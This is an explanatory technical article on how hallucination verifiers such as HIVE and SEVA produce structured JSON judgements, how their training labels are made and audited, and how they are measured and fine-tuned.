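# Training language models to give structured hallucination judgements, and measuring whether the output is valid and right

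## What a hallucination verifier does and what a structured judgement contains

Large language models can write fluent text that is false or unfounded, and researchers call the false or unfounded parts hallucinations. A hallucination verifier is a second language model that reads an answer or a claim and judges whether it contains a hallucination. Many verifiers return a single label or number. Others return a structured judgement, which is a record with named fields that usually holds a decision, the kind of error, the evidence for the decision and a short explanation.

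Two verifiers of this sort appeared in 2026 with enough documentation to examine their output field by field. *HIVE* (Zhao, Yu and Zhao, 2026) trains a verifier that judges short answers to factual questions, and *SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) trains one that checks a claim against a source document. Both records have fields for evidence and error type, but the contents of those fields differ considerably, partly because the two teams mean different things by "hallucination".

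### Two meanings of hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "hallucination" in language research to machine translation, where it described translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Researchers working on summarisation then used it for anything in a summary that the input document does not support, even if it is true. Once models began to answer questions without a document, the word also came to cover false statements about the world.

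A verifier can check for either of two faults. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls an answer that conflicts with world knowledge a factuality hallucination, and an answer that departs from the material in its prompt a faithfulness hallucination. An answer can have one fault without the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the context dates the founding of Google to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the context. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model is given a text saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where he lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would probably call that reply a hallucination, and a researcher on open-domain question answering would not.

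They propose stating three things in advance: a reference world that fixes what is true, the part of that world available to the model, and a policy for conflicts between sources. Each claim in an output is then labelled true, false or unknown, and the output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. The reply about Holmes is a hallucination if the policy ranks the passage about Baker Street above real-world facts, but not if it ranks the facts higher.

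In practice, verifiers depart from this definition in how they treat unknown claims. Liu and colleagues would mark a claim as unknown if nobody can evaluate it. Zhao and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated unless the reference answers establish that it is correct. Yuan and colleagues use the label "Not Attributable" both for claims that the source contradicts and for claims that it does not address. Each choice is defensible, but hallucination rates measured under different rules are not directly comparable.

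The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination have more than one definition, so it is worth checking which one a paper uses. Originally, an intrinsic hallucination contradicted the source, and an extrinsic one went beyond what the source could confirm. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the HalluLens benchmark has since redefined extrinsic hallucinations as statements unsupported by knowledge the model should have encountered during pretraining.

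### What the verifier gets to see

In the simplest setting, the verifier sees only a question and an answer, so it has to rely on what it learned in training. Zhao and colleagues train a text-only verifier of this kind as a comparison for HIVE. They use reference answers, which the verifier never sees, to help make the training labels.

SEVA takes a claim and a source text and judges whether the source fully supports the claim. It should not use world knowledge, although nothing prevents a language model from using what it learned in training.

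HIVE also gives the verifier signals from inside the model that generated the answer. It checks diffusion language models, which produce text by revising a whole sequence over a number of denoising steps. At every step, each layer of the network computes internal vectors, called hidden states, for the tokens. HIVE keeps compressed hidden states from the last eight steps and treats each combination of a step and a layer as one candidate. Dream-7B, a diffusion model with 28 layers, therefore has 224 candidates. A small trained selector scores them and passes the top 16 to the verifier as vectors placed before the text of the question and answer.

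### Tokens, JSON and schemas

Both verifiers are conventional language models built on Qwen2.5, a family of open models that write from left to right, one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, digit or punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The decoding procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the process with the longer text. Each token can therefore depend only on the text to its left.

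JSON is a plain-text data format. A JSON object consists of field names and values between braces, and a value may be a number, a string, a list or another object. The simplest verdict has one field. For example, *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) has judge models return `{"answer": "not_harmful"}`. A schema specifies which fields must be present and which values each may take. It can also make the allowed values of one field depend on another. In HIVE, for example, an answer judged correct must have the error type "none".

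The model generates the structured judgement as ordinary text, from left to right. This does not by itself guarantee that a brace closes or that an error type comes from the permitted list, so developers have to train the model to follow the format or enforce it. A record can also follow every rule of its schema and still be wrong in every field.

### The basic measures

Accuracy is the share of judgements that match the reference labels. It can make a verifier look better than it is when one label is much more common than the other. In one of HIVE's datasets, which contains Dream's answers to NQOpenLike questions, 82.6% of the answers count as hallucinated, so a program that flagged every answer would be 82.6% accurate.

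Precision is the share of flagged items that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated items that the verifier flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it stays low if either is low. On ClearFacts, a benchmark of 1,590 claims with sources, the 3-billion-parameter version of SEVA flagged 74.6% of the unsupported claims (its recall) and wrongly flagged 35.9% of the supported ones. In a batch with 100 claims of each kind, those rates would give about 75 right flags and 36 wrong ones, for a precision of about 68%, an F1 of about 71% and an accuracy of about 69%. Yuan and colleagues instead report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

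AUROC applies to verifiers that give a continuous score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so random guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. Zhao and colleagues report 88.54% for the text-only verifier and 92.36% for HIVE on Dream's answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA.

### From a label to a record

With only a single label, a user can do little except accept or discard the answer. Yuan and colleagues point out that when an agent's claim fails such a check, the label doesn't show whether the agent inflated a percentage, swapped a name or invented a qualifier. If the judgement has more fields, a person can audit the grounds for the decision. A system can also use the fields to route answers, for instance by sending incomplete ones back to the generator and invented ones to a reviewer. If the judgement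 includes a proposed fix, another program can apply it.

Multi-field verdicts predate current language models. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims about Wikipedia content, each labelled Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. For the first two labels, a system also had to return the sentences that justified its verdict. The best baseline in the paper labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but only 31.87% when the evidence also had to be right, so more than a third of its correct labels came without correct evidence.

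*ANAH* (Ji, Gu and colleagues, 2024) annotates each sentence of an answer with a fragment from a reference document, then a hallucination type (none, contradictory, unverifiable, or no fact to check), then a correction where one applies. For example, one answer in the dataset credits Omar Khayyam with a "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle". The annotation quotes the list of his surviving works, marks the sentence as contradictory and substitutes "On the division of a quadrant of a circle". ANAH has no separate yes-or-no field because the type already shows whether a sentence is hallucinated.

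### HIVE's record

One of HIVE's examples asks for the beautiful sister of the twins Castor and Pollux who was also the mother of Hermione. The answer under test is Leda. In the myth Leda is the twins' mother, and the woman in question is Helen. The verifier's training target for this example has four fields, in this order:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| `decision` | 0 |
| `hallucination_type` | factual_error |
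| `evidence.pairs` | 16 pairs of numbers, starting with (2, 27) and (3, 27) |
| `rationale` | One sentence: the answer is likely hallucinated, and the suspect words are "Leda (or Leta)" |

The decision is easy to misread. In HIVE, 0 means hallucinated and 1 means correct, but the evaluation treats hallucinated answers as the positive class, which most software codes as 1. Zhao and colleagues therefore calculate the hallucination score as one minus the probability of a 1. Omitting this step would turn an AUROC of 92.36% into 7.64%, an obvious error. A mix-up over the positive class is harder to spot in F1, because both values look plausible. HIVE's F1 on Dream's TriviaQA answers is 87.8% with hallucinated answers as the positive class, and the other rates in the same results imply that the same predictions would score about 80% with correct answers as the positive class.

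The type field allows seven values. "None" is for correct answers. A factual error is a concrete wrong fact, name or number, while a fabrication is a more substantial invention. "Unsupported" applies when the reference answers are missing or insufficient to check the answer. The remaining types are incomplete answers, irrelevant answers and reasoning errors. An answer that leaves out a required date counts as hallucinated, so HIVE is closer to judging that the answer is incorrect than that the model made something up.

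The evidence field contains 16 pairs of numbers and no text. Each pair identifies a denoising step and a layer whose hidden state the selector picked. The prompt already lists the pairs, and the verifier has to copy them in the same order. A reader can tell from (2, 27) where in the diffusion model the selected signal came from, but cannot use that to check anything about Leda. Only the rationale points to the offending words, and the right answer, Helen, does not appear anywhere in the record.

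### SEVA's record

The example that Yuan and colleagues use for SEVA has the claim "60% of participants significantly improved" and the source "60% of subjects showed improvement". The output holds these parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Evidence alignment | "60% of participants" with "60% of subjects": match; "significantly improved": not found |
| Reasoning steps | The percentage matches: supported; the qualifier is absent: not supported |
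| Label | Not Attributable |
| Confidence | 0.85 |
| Error type | Scope inflation |
| Suggested fix | Remove "significantly" |

In SEVA, the evidence is a set of paired text spans. Each alignment entry pairs a span from the claim with one from the source and labels the pair as match, mismatch or not found. A reader with both texts can check every entry, and a program can at least confirm that the quoted spans appear in the claim and the source. The evidence may still be unsound, but a person can begin to examine it, which HIVE's number pairs do not allow.

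Each reasoning step covers one part of the claim and contains cited source text, a judgement (supported, partially supported or not supported) and an explanation. The error type and the fix appear only when the label is Not Attributable. The six error types are numerical exaggeration, negation flip, scope inflation, temporal shift, entity substitution and fabrication. Yuan and colleagues designed them to be mutually exclusive, but a careful annotator could reasonably have chosen fabrication for their own example instead. They define fabrication as information absent from the source, and the word "significantly" in the example is absent from the source.

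A complete record can still be wrong. In one example, SEVA compared the claim that a policy "was implemented to reduce emissions" with a source about a regulation with "the goal of lowering greenhouse gas output". It marked the two phrases as a mismatch, diagnosed scope inflation and proposed a rewording, but the reference label is Attributable. A bare "Not Attributable" would have been just as wrong, but the alignment lets a reviewer find the mistaken step in a few seconds.

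### Why the order of the fields matters

The verifier writes from left to right, so each field can influence only the fields after it. HIVE writes the decision (0 or 1) first, so the rationale cannot change it. Whatever led to the decision happened inside the network before the model wrote the first field, and the rationale is an explanation after the fact.

SEVA's format puts the alignments and reasoning steps before the label, and the error type and fix after it. This order means the model can base the label on the written analysis, but it may instead have effectively chosen a label early and then written steps to support it.

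How much the order of explanation and verdict affects accuracy seems to depend on how much reasoning the task needs. On hard mathematics problems, *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini was 60% accurate when it could reason freely and 10% accurate when a forced function call left it no room to reason before answering. The judge schema in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) puts the explanation before the verdict to avoid this kind of loss.

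The order of the verdict and justification seems to matter less when a model checks a claim against supplied evidence. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) asked models for both fields in JSON, in each order, on 500 real-world claims. Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.7% with the verdict first and 72.5% with the justification first. Qwen3-8B scored 89.5% with the verdict first and 88.0% with the justification first, but it ran in a mode that lets it reason before it writes any field. These are single runs, and with 500 claims a gap of two or three points could easily be chance. The prompts also included the correct evidence, so the result may not carry over to a verifier like HIVE's, which must judge an answer from memory and hidden states without that evidence.

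Devasier also ran two interventions on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that can fill in fields in any order. When he supplied a wrong verdict and let the model write the justification, it rationalised the error in 56% of cases. When he supplied those flawed justifications and let the model fill in only the verdict, accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% when human annotators had written the justifications. So a model that gives its verdict first can plausibly justify a wrong one, and a model that reasons first can carry a reasoning error into its verdict. LLaDA does not write from left to right as the Qwen-based verifiers do, and the size of either effect in HIVE or SEVA is unknown.

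## Making the training labels

To train a verifier that returns several fields, developers need examples with a suitable value in every field, and few datasets have them. TriviaQA and similar question-answering datasets contain questions and lists of accepted answers (gold answers), but nothing about the mistakes a model might make. FEVER has no error types. ANAH comes closer but has no field for a rationale.

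Writing complete records by hand would be slow, and HIVE's six combinations of model and dataset contain about 335,000 answers. So both teams used a language model to write much of the training target.

| Field | Origin in HIVE | Origin in SEVA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | A judge model, then rule-based repairs | A teacher model |
| Type | The same judge and repairs | The same teacher |
| Evidence | The selector's list of steps and layers | The same teacher |
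| Rationale | Apparently a template with a slot for the suspect words | The same teacher |

### HIVE's judge and its seven types

Zhao and colleagues have each diffusion model write one answer per question. They then give the question, all the gold answers and the model's answer to a judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The judge returns a JSON object with a label, a confidence value, a hallucination type, a suspect span (the shortest piece of the answer that contains the error) and a rationale. It should give the label 1 only if the answer means the same as at least one gold answer, and 0 otherwise, including when the match is uncertain.

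The judge also has to choose one of seven types:

| Value | When the judge should use it |
|---|---|
| `none` | The answer is correct |
| `factual_error` | The answer clearly contradicts the gold answers |
| `fabrication` | The answer invents an entity, paper, law or quotation |
| `incomplete` | The answer lacks a name, number or date that the question requires |
| `irrelevant` | The answer is about another topic |
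| `reasoning_error` | Invalid reasoning leads to a wrong conclusion |
| `unsupported` | The gold answers are missing or insufficient to check the answer |

These categories overlap. For example, an answer that names a novelist who never existed is a fabrication, but it also contradicts the gold answer. The prompt therefore sets priorities for wrong answers. An answer that contradicts the gold answer is a factual error, and an answer with a missing element is incomplete only if there is no contradiction.

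Under these rules, the invented novelist is a factual error. Most wrong answers to short factual questions conflict with the gold answer, so many fabrications probably count as factual errors. Reasoning errors are also hard to identify, because the diffusion models write at most 32 tokens and an answer that short rarely shows how the model reached it.

The judge's prompt and the description of the output schema also define fabrication somewhat differently. The prompt defines it as inventing something that does not exist, which is narrower than the schema's "more substantial" invention. An invented anecdote about a real person fits the schema's definition better.

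### Repairs and the finished target

A program then checks the judge's output and repairs it with fixed rules. If the final label is 1, the program sets the type to "none" and clears the suspect span. If the label is 0, the span must appear word for word in the answer, and the program cleans up any span that does not. It also replaces missing or disallowed types with valid ones.

Some repairs can change the decision itself. When a question asks for several things, the program checks whether the answer covers enough of them. It also compares the answer with the gold answers, using strict and looser matching, and can overrule the judge if the comparison conflicts with the judge's decision. Zhao and colleagues separately record whether a gold answer appears anywhere in the model's answer, but do not train on that indicator. A simple text match would accept "It was not *Arthur's Magazine*" when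 the gold answer is *Arthur's Magazine*.

If the program cannot find a valid JSON object in the judge's output, it labels the answer as incorrect, with the type "incomplete" if there are gold answers and "unsupported" if there are none. This prevents a failed judgement from marking a bad answer as correct, but it can also put a correct answer in the training data as "incomplete" only because the judge's output was badly formatted. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

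The judge writes a rationale, but the verifier's target seems to use a different one. In the Castor and Pollux example, the target sentence begins "Based on the provided hidden evidence" and ends with the suspect span. The judge received no hidden evidence, so it probably did not write that sentence. Zhao and colleagues call the target rationale "automatically constructed", which suggests that a program inserted the judge's span into a template. If so, the verifier learns to fill in a standard sentence whose opening words do not describe how the decision was made.

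### The human audit

Zhao and colleagues checked the automatic labels on 120 answers from the test sets. They drew 20 from each of the six combinations of diffusion model and dataset, 10 automatically labelled correct and 10 incorrect. Two annotators labelled every answer without seeing the judge's output. The team measured the annotators' agreement before the two discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels.

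| | Annotators agree | Cohen's kappa | Automatic label matches final human label | Macro-F1 of automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 94.17% | 0.883 | 92.50% | 92.46% |
| Type | 83.33% | 0.799 | 78.33% | 80.82% |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label. If two annotators each call a random half of the answers correct, they will agree on about 50% of them. For the decisions, kappa is (0.9417 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.883.

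The automatic decision labels are fairly accurate. They were right for 111 of the 120 answers, and with a sample of this size, the true rate for similar answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 96%.

The agreement figures for type are harder to interpret. An agreement of 83.33% and a kappa of 0.799 imply a chance agreement of about 17%. But if roughly half of the 120 answers had the type "none", that type alone would produce about 25% chance agreement. The published figures would fit if only the 60 answers labelled incorrect were counted, although Zhao and colleagues present the audit as covering all 120.

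If the 78.33% covers all 120 answers, about 55 of the 94 matches are probably correct answers with the type "none", so the automatic type would be right for only about 65% of the hallucinated answers. In either case, the types are noisier than the decisions, which limits what a score for type accuracy can mean.

The balanced sample also makes it hard to estimate how many training labels are wrong. Half of the audited answers have the label "hallucinated", compared with between 61% and 83% in the full datasets. The estimate therefore depends on how many of the judge's nine errors fall under each label, which Zhao and colleagues do not report. If all nine were correct answers marked as hallucinated, the error rate would be 15% among the 60 answers with that label, and at the same rate about 12% of all labels for Dream's NQOpenLike answers would be wrong. If all nine were hallucinated answers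 marked as correct, the figure would be below 3%.

### SEVA's teacher and its six types

SEVA's training examples come from ANLI (Adversarial Natural Language Inference), a dataset of text pairs. Each pair has a label for whether the first text entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. SEVA treats entailment as Attributable and the other two labels as Not Attributable.

Yuan and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, to annotate 4,992 of these examples. It acts as a teacher, which means that the verifier will learn to reproduce its output. The prompt contains two worked examples and asks for an alignment entry for every part of the claim, at least two reasoning steps, and source text in each step. It also asks for one of SEVA's six error types when a claim fails:

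| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Numerical exaggeration | The claim raises or lowers a number |
| Negation flip | The claim adds or removes a negation |
| Scope inflation | The claim overgeneralises something specific |
| Temporal shift | The claim changes a time |
| Entity substitution | The claim swaps one entity for another |
| Fabrication | The source does not contain the information |

HIVE's types mostly describe how a response fails to answer the question, while SEVA's describe how a claim departs from its source. The two lists share only the name "fabrication", which means something different in each. In SEVA, a true statement counts as a fabrication if the source does not contain it.

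A program accepts the teacher's record if it passes four checks. The record must be valid JSON with the alignments, reasoning steps, label and confidence present. Each alignment must have an allowed status, each reasoning step must have an allowed judgement, and the confidence must lie between 0 and 1. None of these checks covers the error type or the proposed fix. ANLI has no gold labels for SEVA's six error types, so the team could not compare the teacher's error types with human labels, and they report no audit like HIVE's.

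ANLI has a human label for each pair, so the teacher's decisions could have been checked against those labels. None of the four checks does this, and the published part of the prompt does not give the teacher the ANLI label. This could be a substantial source of error. GPT-4o-mini was 69.9% accurate on ClearFacts when Yuan and colleagues asked it for SEVA's format without worked examples. Its accuracy on ANLI may well be different, but a record with every field in place can still have the wrong label.

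### What happens to failed records

The teacher has up to three attempts to produce a record that passes the checks, and if all three fail, the example is dropped from the training set. Yuan and colleagues report an acceptance rate of about 92%. If this is the share of examples that eventually passed, roughly 400 examples were dropped. If it is the share of individual attempts that passed, nearly all examples would pass within three attempts, provided that failures were independent.

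Dropped examples are unlikely to be a random sample. A claim with many parts needs a longer record, which gives the teacher more chances to omit a field or leave a bracket open. Removing those examples would leave the verifier with fewer complicated claims to train on, where a detailed record is most useful. Retries have a similar weakness, since the program keeps the first record that passes, even if an earlier one had better reasoning but failed because of a misplaced comma.

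HIVE keeps its failures and gives them a default label, which preserves the mix of questions but puts wrong labels into the data. SEVA's approach avoids those wrong labels but may change the mix. Developers could estimate either effect by publishing the number of failures and comparing the failed examples with the rest by length, dataset and gold label, but neither team does this.

### Injecting a known error

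Developers can start with correct text and ask a model to introduce a particular type of mistake, instead of asking it to diagnose an existing one. They then know the type from the instruction, and they can produce as many examples of a rare type as they want.

*EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier for clinical rationales, which explain why a patient's record points to a risk such as autism or early death. GPT-4o-mini alters individual steps of a rationale to introduce one of five types of error, including hallucination and factual inaccuracy. The team then fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on the altered steps. After each step, the verifier gives the probability that the step is correct and the probability of each error type. The team adapted this method from one that Wang and colleagues published in 2025 for checking clinical notes written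 by AI.

The error type is only reliable if the model that makes the change follows the instruction. The model might introduce a different error, or rephrase the step without making it false. At a later stage of SEVA's development, Yuan and colleagues address this by filtering new training examples, which they generate by altering supported claims. For example, they change "Revenue grew by 15%" to "Revenue grew by 35%", and turn "Apple released iPhone in 2007" into a claim about Samsung. They keep an example only if a person could detect the change, the new claim reads fluently and it contains the intended error. About 15% of the generated examples fail these filters.

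They list the change from "CEO announced merger" to "CEO denied merger" under a strategy called "paraphrase", although the new claim reverses the meaning of the original. It is still a useful example of an unsupported claim, but a developer who used the strategy's name as the error type would teach the verifier the wrong category.

Even when injected errors are of the right type, they may not resemble the errors that models make on their own. Editing one detail in a correct sentence produces a small, local error, but a model that is wrong about a topic may write a whole paragraph in which every detail fits the same false idea. A verifier could also learn to recognise the style of the edits, which would help on synthetic test data but not on real answers. Finally, a filter that keeps only errors a person can detect tends to remove the subtle ones.

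SEVA provides some indirect evidence on this problem. After Yuan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version on 1,122 altered claims, its macro-F1 rose from 57.1% to 68.0% on HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinations generated by language models, but fell from 68.8% to 58.6% on TruthfulQA, which covers common human misconceptions. Training on 7,787 examples that mixed altered claims with earlier data gave 72.0% on HaluEval and 56.4% on TruthfulQA.

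In one TruthfulQA example, the claim is that eating carrots significantly improves night vision in healthy adults. According to the source, extra vitamin A makes no measurable difference to adults who already get enough. The model rejected the claim before it was trained on altered claims, but accepted it after a later round of training. Yuan and colleagues think the model learned from the altered claims to look for changed names and numbers, and became more lenient about qualifiers such as "significantly".

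This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The altered claims targeted the error types on which the model had performed worst, and the experiment didn't compare them with randomly chosen altered claims or naturally occurring errors. The tests used only 200 claims from HaluEval and 400 from TruthfulQA. The results suggest only that improving accuracy on one source of errors may reduce it on another, so a verifier trained on injected errors should also be tested on natural ones.

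### How the judge's definition changes the labels

A judge can follow its instructions perfectly and still produce the wrong labels for the developer's purpose. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) tested how much a judge's labels depend on the definition of hallucination in its prompt.

They compare two definitions of hallucination that follow the split between faithfulness and factuality. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is hallucinated if it makes any claim that the reference answer doesn't support. Under factual correctness, it is hallucinated only if it contradicts the reference or includes a false specific detail. The definitions therefore differ on answers that add true information missing from the reference. For example, if the reference answer to a question about the colour of a clear sky is "blue" and the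 model adds that the shade is called cerulean, the answer is hallucinated under the first definition but not under the second.

Three open models each answered the same 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, giving 900 answers. One person labelled all of them for factual correctness, using outside sources when the reference was not enough. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers, and agreement between the two was a kappa of 0.808.

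To separate the effect of the definition from the effect of a longer prompt, the team wrote a short and a structured version of each. GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, then judged all 900 answers with all four prompts:

| Definition | Prompt | Kappa with human labels | Correct answers flagged | Hallucinations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference faithfulness | Short | 0.409 | 266 | 13 |
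| Reference faithfulness | Structured | 0.305 | 317 | 15 |
| Factual correctness | Short | 0.714 | 60 | 67 |
| Factual correctness | Structured | 0.739 | 56 | 60 |

Changing the definition in the short prompt changed the label of 29.6% of the answers, while adding structure to the factual-correctness prompt changed only 4.3%. The errors also became more balanced. Under reference faithfulness, most of them were answers that the human annotator had accepted.

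These are errors only if factual correctness is the goal. Reference faithfulness is the appropriate definition for SEVA, which is supposed to reject anything the source does not support. Valjakka and colleagues object to benchmarks that aim to measure factual correctness but label answers by their similarity to a short reference.

The problem persists with a more capable judge. With the short faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 answers that the human had accepted, while Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 84. With the structured factual-correctness prompt, the numbers fell to 76 and 54. The two models evidently interpreted the first prompt differently, which a developer who tried only one of them would not have noticed.

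The experiment also included Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that labels HIVE's data. With the faithfulness prompt, it wrongly flagged 278 answers and missed 48 hallucinations. With the structured factual-correctness prompt, it wrongly flagged 95 and missed 122. Even with this better-matched definition, it made 217 errors in 900 judgements, an accuracy of about 76%.

That is far below the 92.50% in HIVE's audit, but HIVE's answers are at most 32 tokens long, and its program can correct the judge by matching the gold answers. Length seems to matter a lot. The three judges that agreed best with the human annotator disagreed with the annotator on only 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. HIVE's results may therefore be weak evidence about labels for longer answers.

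HIVE's definition also differs from both of theirs. Its judge checks whether an answer means the same as a gold answer, so "I am not sure" counts as hallucinated. Valjakka and colleagues would not count it, because it makes no false claim. The HIVE prompt does not specify how to treat a correct answer that adds other true information. The human annotators in HIVE's audit also judged correctness against the gold answers, so their agreement with the judge supports the labels under HIVE's definition, but it cannot show that an answer labelled as hallucinated contains a false statement.

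### When the judge and the verifier share a base model

HIVE uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both as the judge that makes the labels and as the base model for the verifier. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this may introduce bias but do not measure it.

A judge and a verifier built from the same base model could make the same mistakes. For example, the judge might tend to accept answers that name a film's director when the question asks for its producer. Those answers would be labelled "correct" in both the training and test data. The verifier might already share this tendency, and training would reinforce it. When the verifier repeated the mistake on a test answer, the evaluation would count its judgement as right. Any verifier can learn its judge's errors from the labels, but one with the same base model may learn them more easily.

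Some features of HIVE should limit the problem. The judge and the verifier do different tasks, because only the judge sees the gold answers. If the judge misreads a list of gold answers, that mistake has no direct equivalent in the verifier. The rule-based repairs also change some labels for reasons unrelated to Qwen.

The bias would affect some of HIVE's comparisons more than others. The text-only verifier has the same base model and labels as HIVE, so shared mistakes should raise both scores, and the bias is less likely to explain the gap between them. Detectors that do not use Qwen as a verifier don't have this advantage. One of them is TraceDet, which reads the diffusion model's denoising steps directly, so the bias is more likely to explain HIVE's lead over it.

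SEVA avoids this overlap because its teacher is GPT-4o-mini and its verifier is built on Qwen2.5. But GPT-4o-mini both generates SEVA's altered claims and checks whether they contain the intended error, which creates a similar problem. If the model applies the wrong definition of scope inflation, it could make the same mistake at both stages.

A direct test would be to label the same answers with a judge from another model family, train a second verifier on those labels and compare both verifiers with human labels. HIVE's audit allows an easier first check. Its 120 answers come from the test sets and already have human labels, so Zhao and colleagues could see whether the verifier makes the same errors as the judge on the nine decisions that the judge got wrong. Nine cases are too few to measure the bias, but if the verifier repeated nearly all of the errors, the larger test would be worth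 running.

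## Supervised fine-tuning on complete judgements

The most direct way to train a verifier on the labels is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to reproduce complete records token by token. HIVE trains its verifier entirely with SFT, and SEVA uses SFT first, then reinforcement learning.

### One training step

Each HIVE training example consists of a prompt and a target, which is the finished JSON record. The prompt contains the instructions, the question, the answer under test, the 16 step-layer pairs and a description of the schema. The training program joins the prompt and target into one sequence and runs the verifier over it. At each position, the program looks up the probability that the verifier gave to the next token in the sequence.

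Only the target should count, because the verifier does not need to learn to write questions or instructions. The program therefore masks the prompt by giving each of its positions the label −100, which makes the training software skip them. The loss is the mean negative log-probability of the tokens that remain:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the T tokens of the target. A token the verifier gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.105 to the sum, and one it gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The program then adjusts the verifier's weights slightly to reduce the loss and moves on to the next examples.

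During training, the verifier predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. It therefore learns to write the type after the correct decision, but in use it writes the type after its own decision, which may be wrong. Every training target with the decision 1 has the type "none", so a verifier that wrongly writes 1 will almost certainly get the type wrong too.

HIVE leaves the original weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct unchanged and uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a small trainable correction to a weight matrix W:

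W′ = W + (α/r)BA

A square matrix as wide as this model has 3,584 rows and 3,584 columns, or about 12.8 million numbers. With a rank r of 8, B has 3,584 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 3,584 columns, so training changes only 57,344 numbers. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and HIVE uses 16, which doubles BA at this rank.

Zhao and colleagues train a separate verifier for each of the six combinations of diffusion model and dataset. Each verifier goes through its training data four times, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and eight examples per update. This takes about 24,500 updates for Dream's 48,902 TriviaQA training answers and about 3,100 for its 6,130 NQOpenLike answers.

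### The decision is one token in about 170

The loss gives every target token the same weight, so long fields contribute more terms than short ones. The Castor and Pollux record shows how uneven this is. Qwen2.5 uses a separate token for each digit, so a pair such as `[2, 27]` takes about seven tokens with its brackets, comma and spaces. Rough counts for the whole record are:

| Part of the target | Estimated tokens | Share |
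|---|---|---|
| Decision (0) | 1 | 0.6% |
| Type (factual_error) | 3 | 2% |
| The 16 step-layer pairs | 110 | 65% |
| Rationale | 30 | 18% |
| Field names and other punctuation | 25 | 15% |

If the program writes JSON without spaces, the pairs take closer to 80 tokens, which is still more than everything else combined.

The verifier probably doesn't spend most of its training learning to copy numbers. The pairs are already in the prompt, in the right order, and language models are good at copying, so the verifier probably soon assigns the copied tokens high probability. Those tokens then have little effect on the weights, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit is p − 1, where p is the token's probability, and this approaches zero as p approaches 1.

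Suppose that after some training the verifier gives each of the 110 pair tokens a probability of 0.9999 and the correct decision a probability of 0.8. The pair tokens together then add about 0.011 to the sum in the loss, while the decision adds 0.223, about 20 times as much.

Because the record is long, the program also divides the decision's loss by about 170. However, HIVE's training software uses the AdamW optimiser by default, which scales its updates by the recent size of the gradients. If every gradient shrinks by the same factor, the updates stay almost the same.

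Besides the decision, the type and the suspect words in the rationale probably contribute most to the training loss. The verifier can't copy the type from the prompt, and although the suspect words appear in the answer, it has to work out which they are. The type labels are also noisy, so some of the loss on that field will remain unless the verifier memorises the training examples.

A verifier that learns to find the wrong words in an answer has to learn something about why the answer is wrong, which should also improve its decision. But training on noisy type labels could change the shared weights in ways that make the decision worse.

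### Giving the decision more weight

Developers who want to protect the decision can give each token its own weight wₜ:

L = −Σₜ wₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / Σₜ wₜ

For example, they could weight the decision at 20, the type at 5 and the pairs at 0. For HIVE, it would be simpler to remove the pairs from the target and have a program add them to the finished record, since the pipeline already has the list. Zhao and colleagues report no field weights, and there seems to be no published comparison of different weights for a hallucination verifier.

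Another option is to teach the short fields first. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with FaithRS, a system that answers questions about satellite and aerial images. Its detector, built on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-2B, first learns to write a decision, a broad category and a list of specific error types. It then trains on full records, which add the causes of the error, the visual evidence and a justification.

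After the short stage, the team could parse 22.3% of the detector's outputs, and the detector's decisions were 53.3% accurate. After the full stage, the parse rate was 56.9% and accuracy was 67.4%. Accuracy is higher than the parse rate at both stages, so the team cannot have counted every failed output as wrong. The stages ran one after the other, so the improvement could come from the additional training as much as from the longer records. The team warns against treating the comparison as a controlled ablation.

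A third approach separates the decision from the text. A classification head is a small layer that reads one of the model's hidden states and returns a probability that the answer is hallucinated. Developers can train it together with the text by adding the two losses, with a factor λ that sets the importance of the decision:

L = L_text + λL_decision

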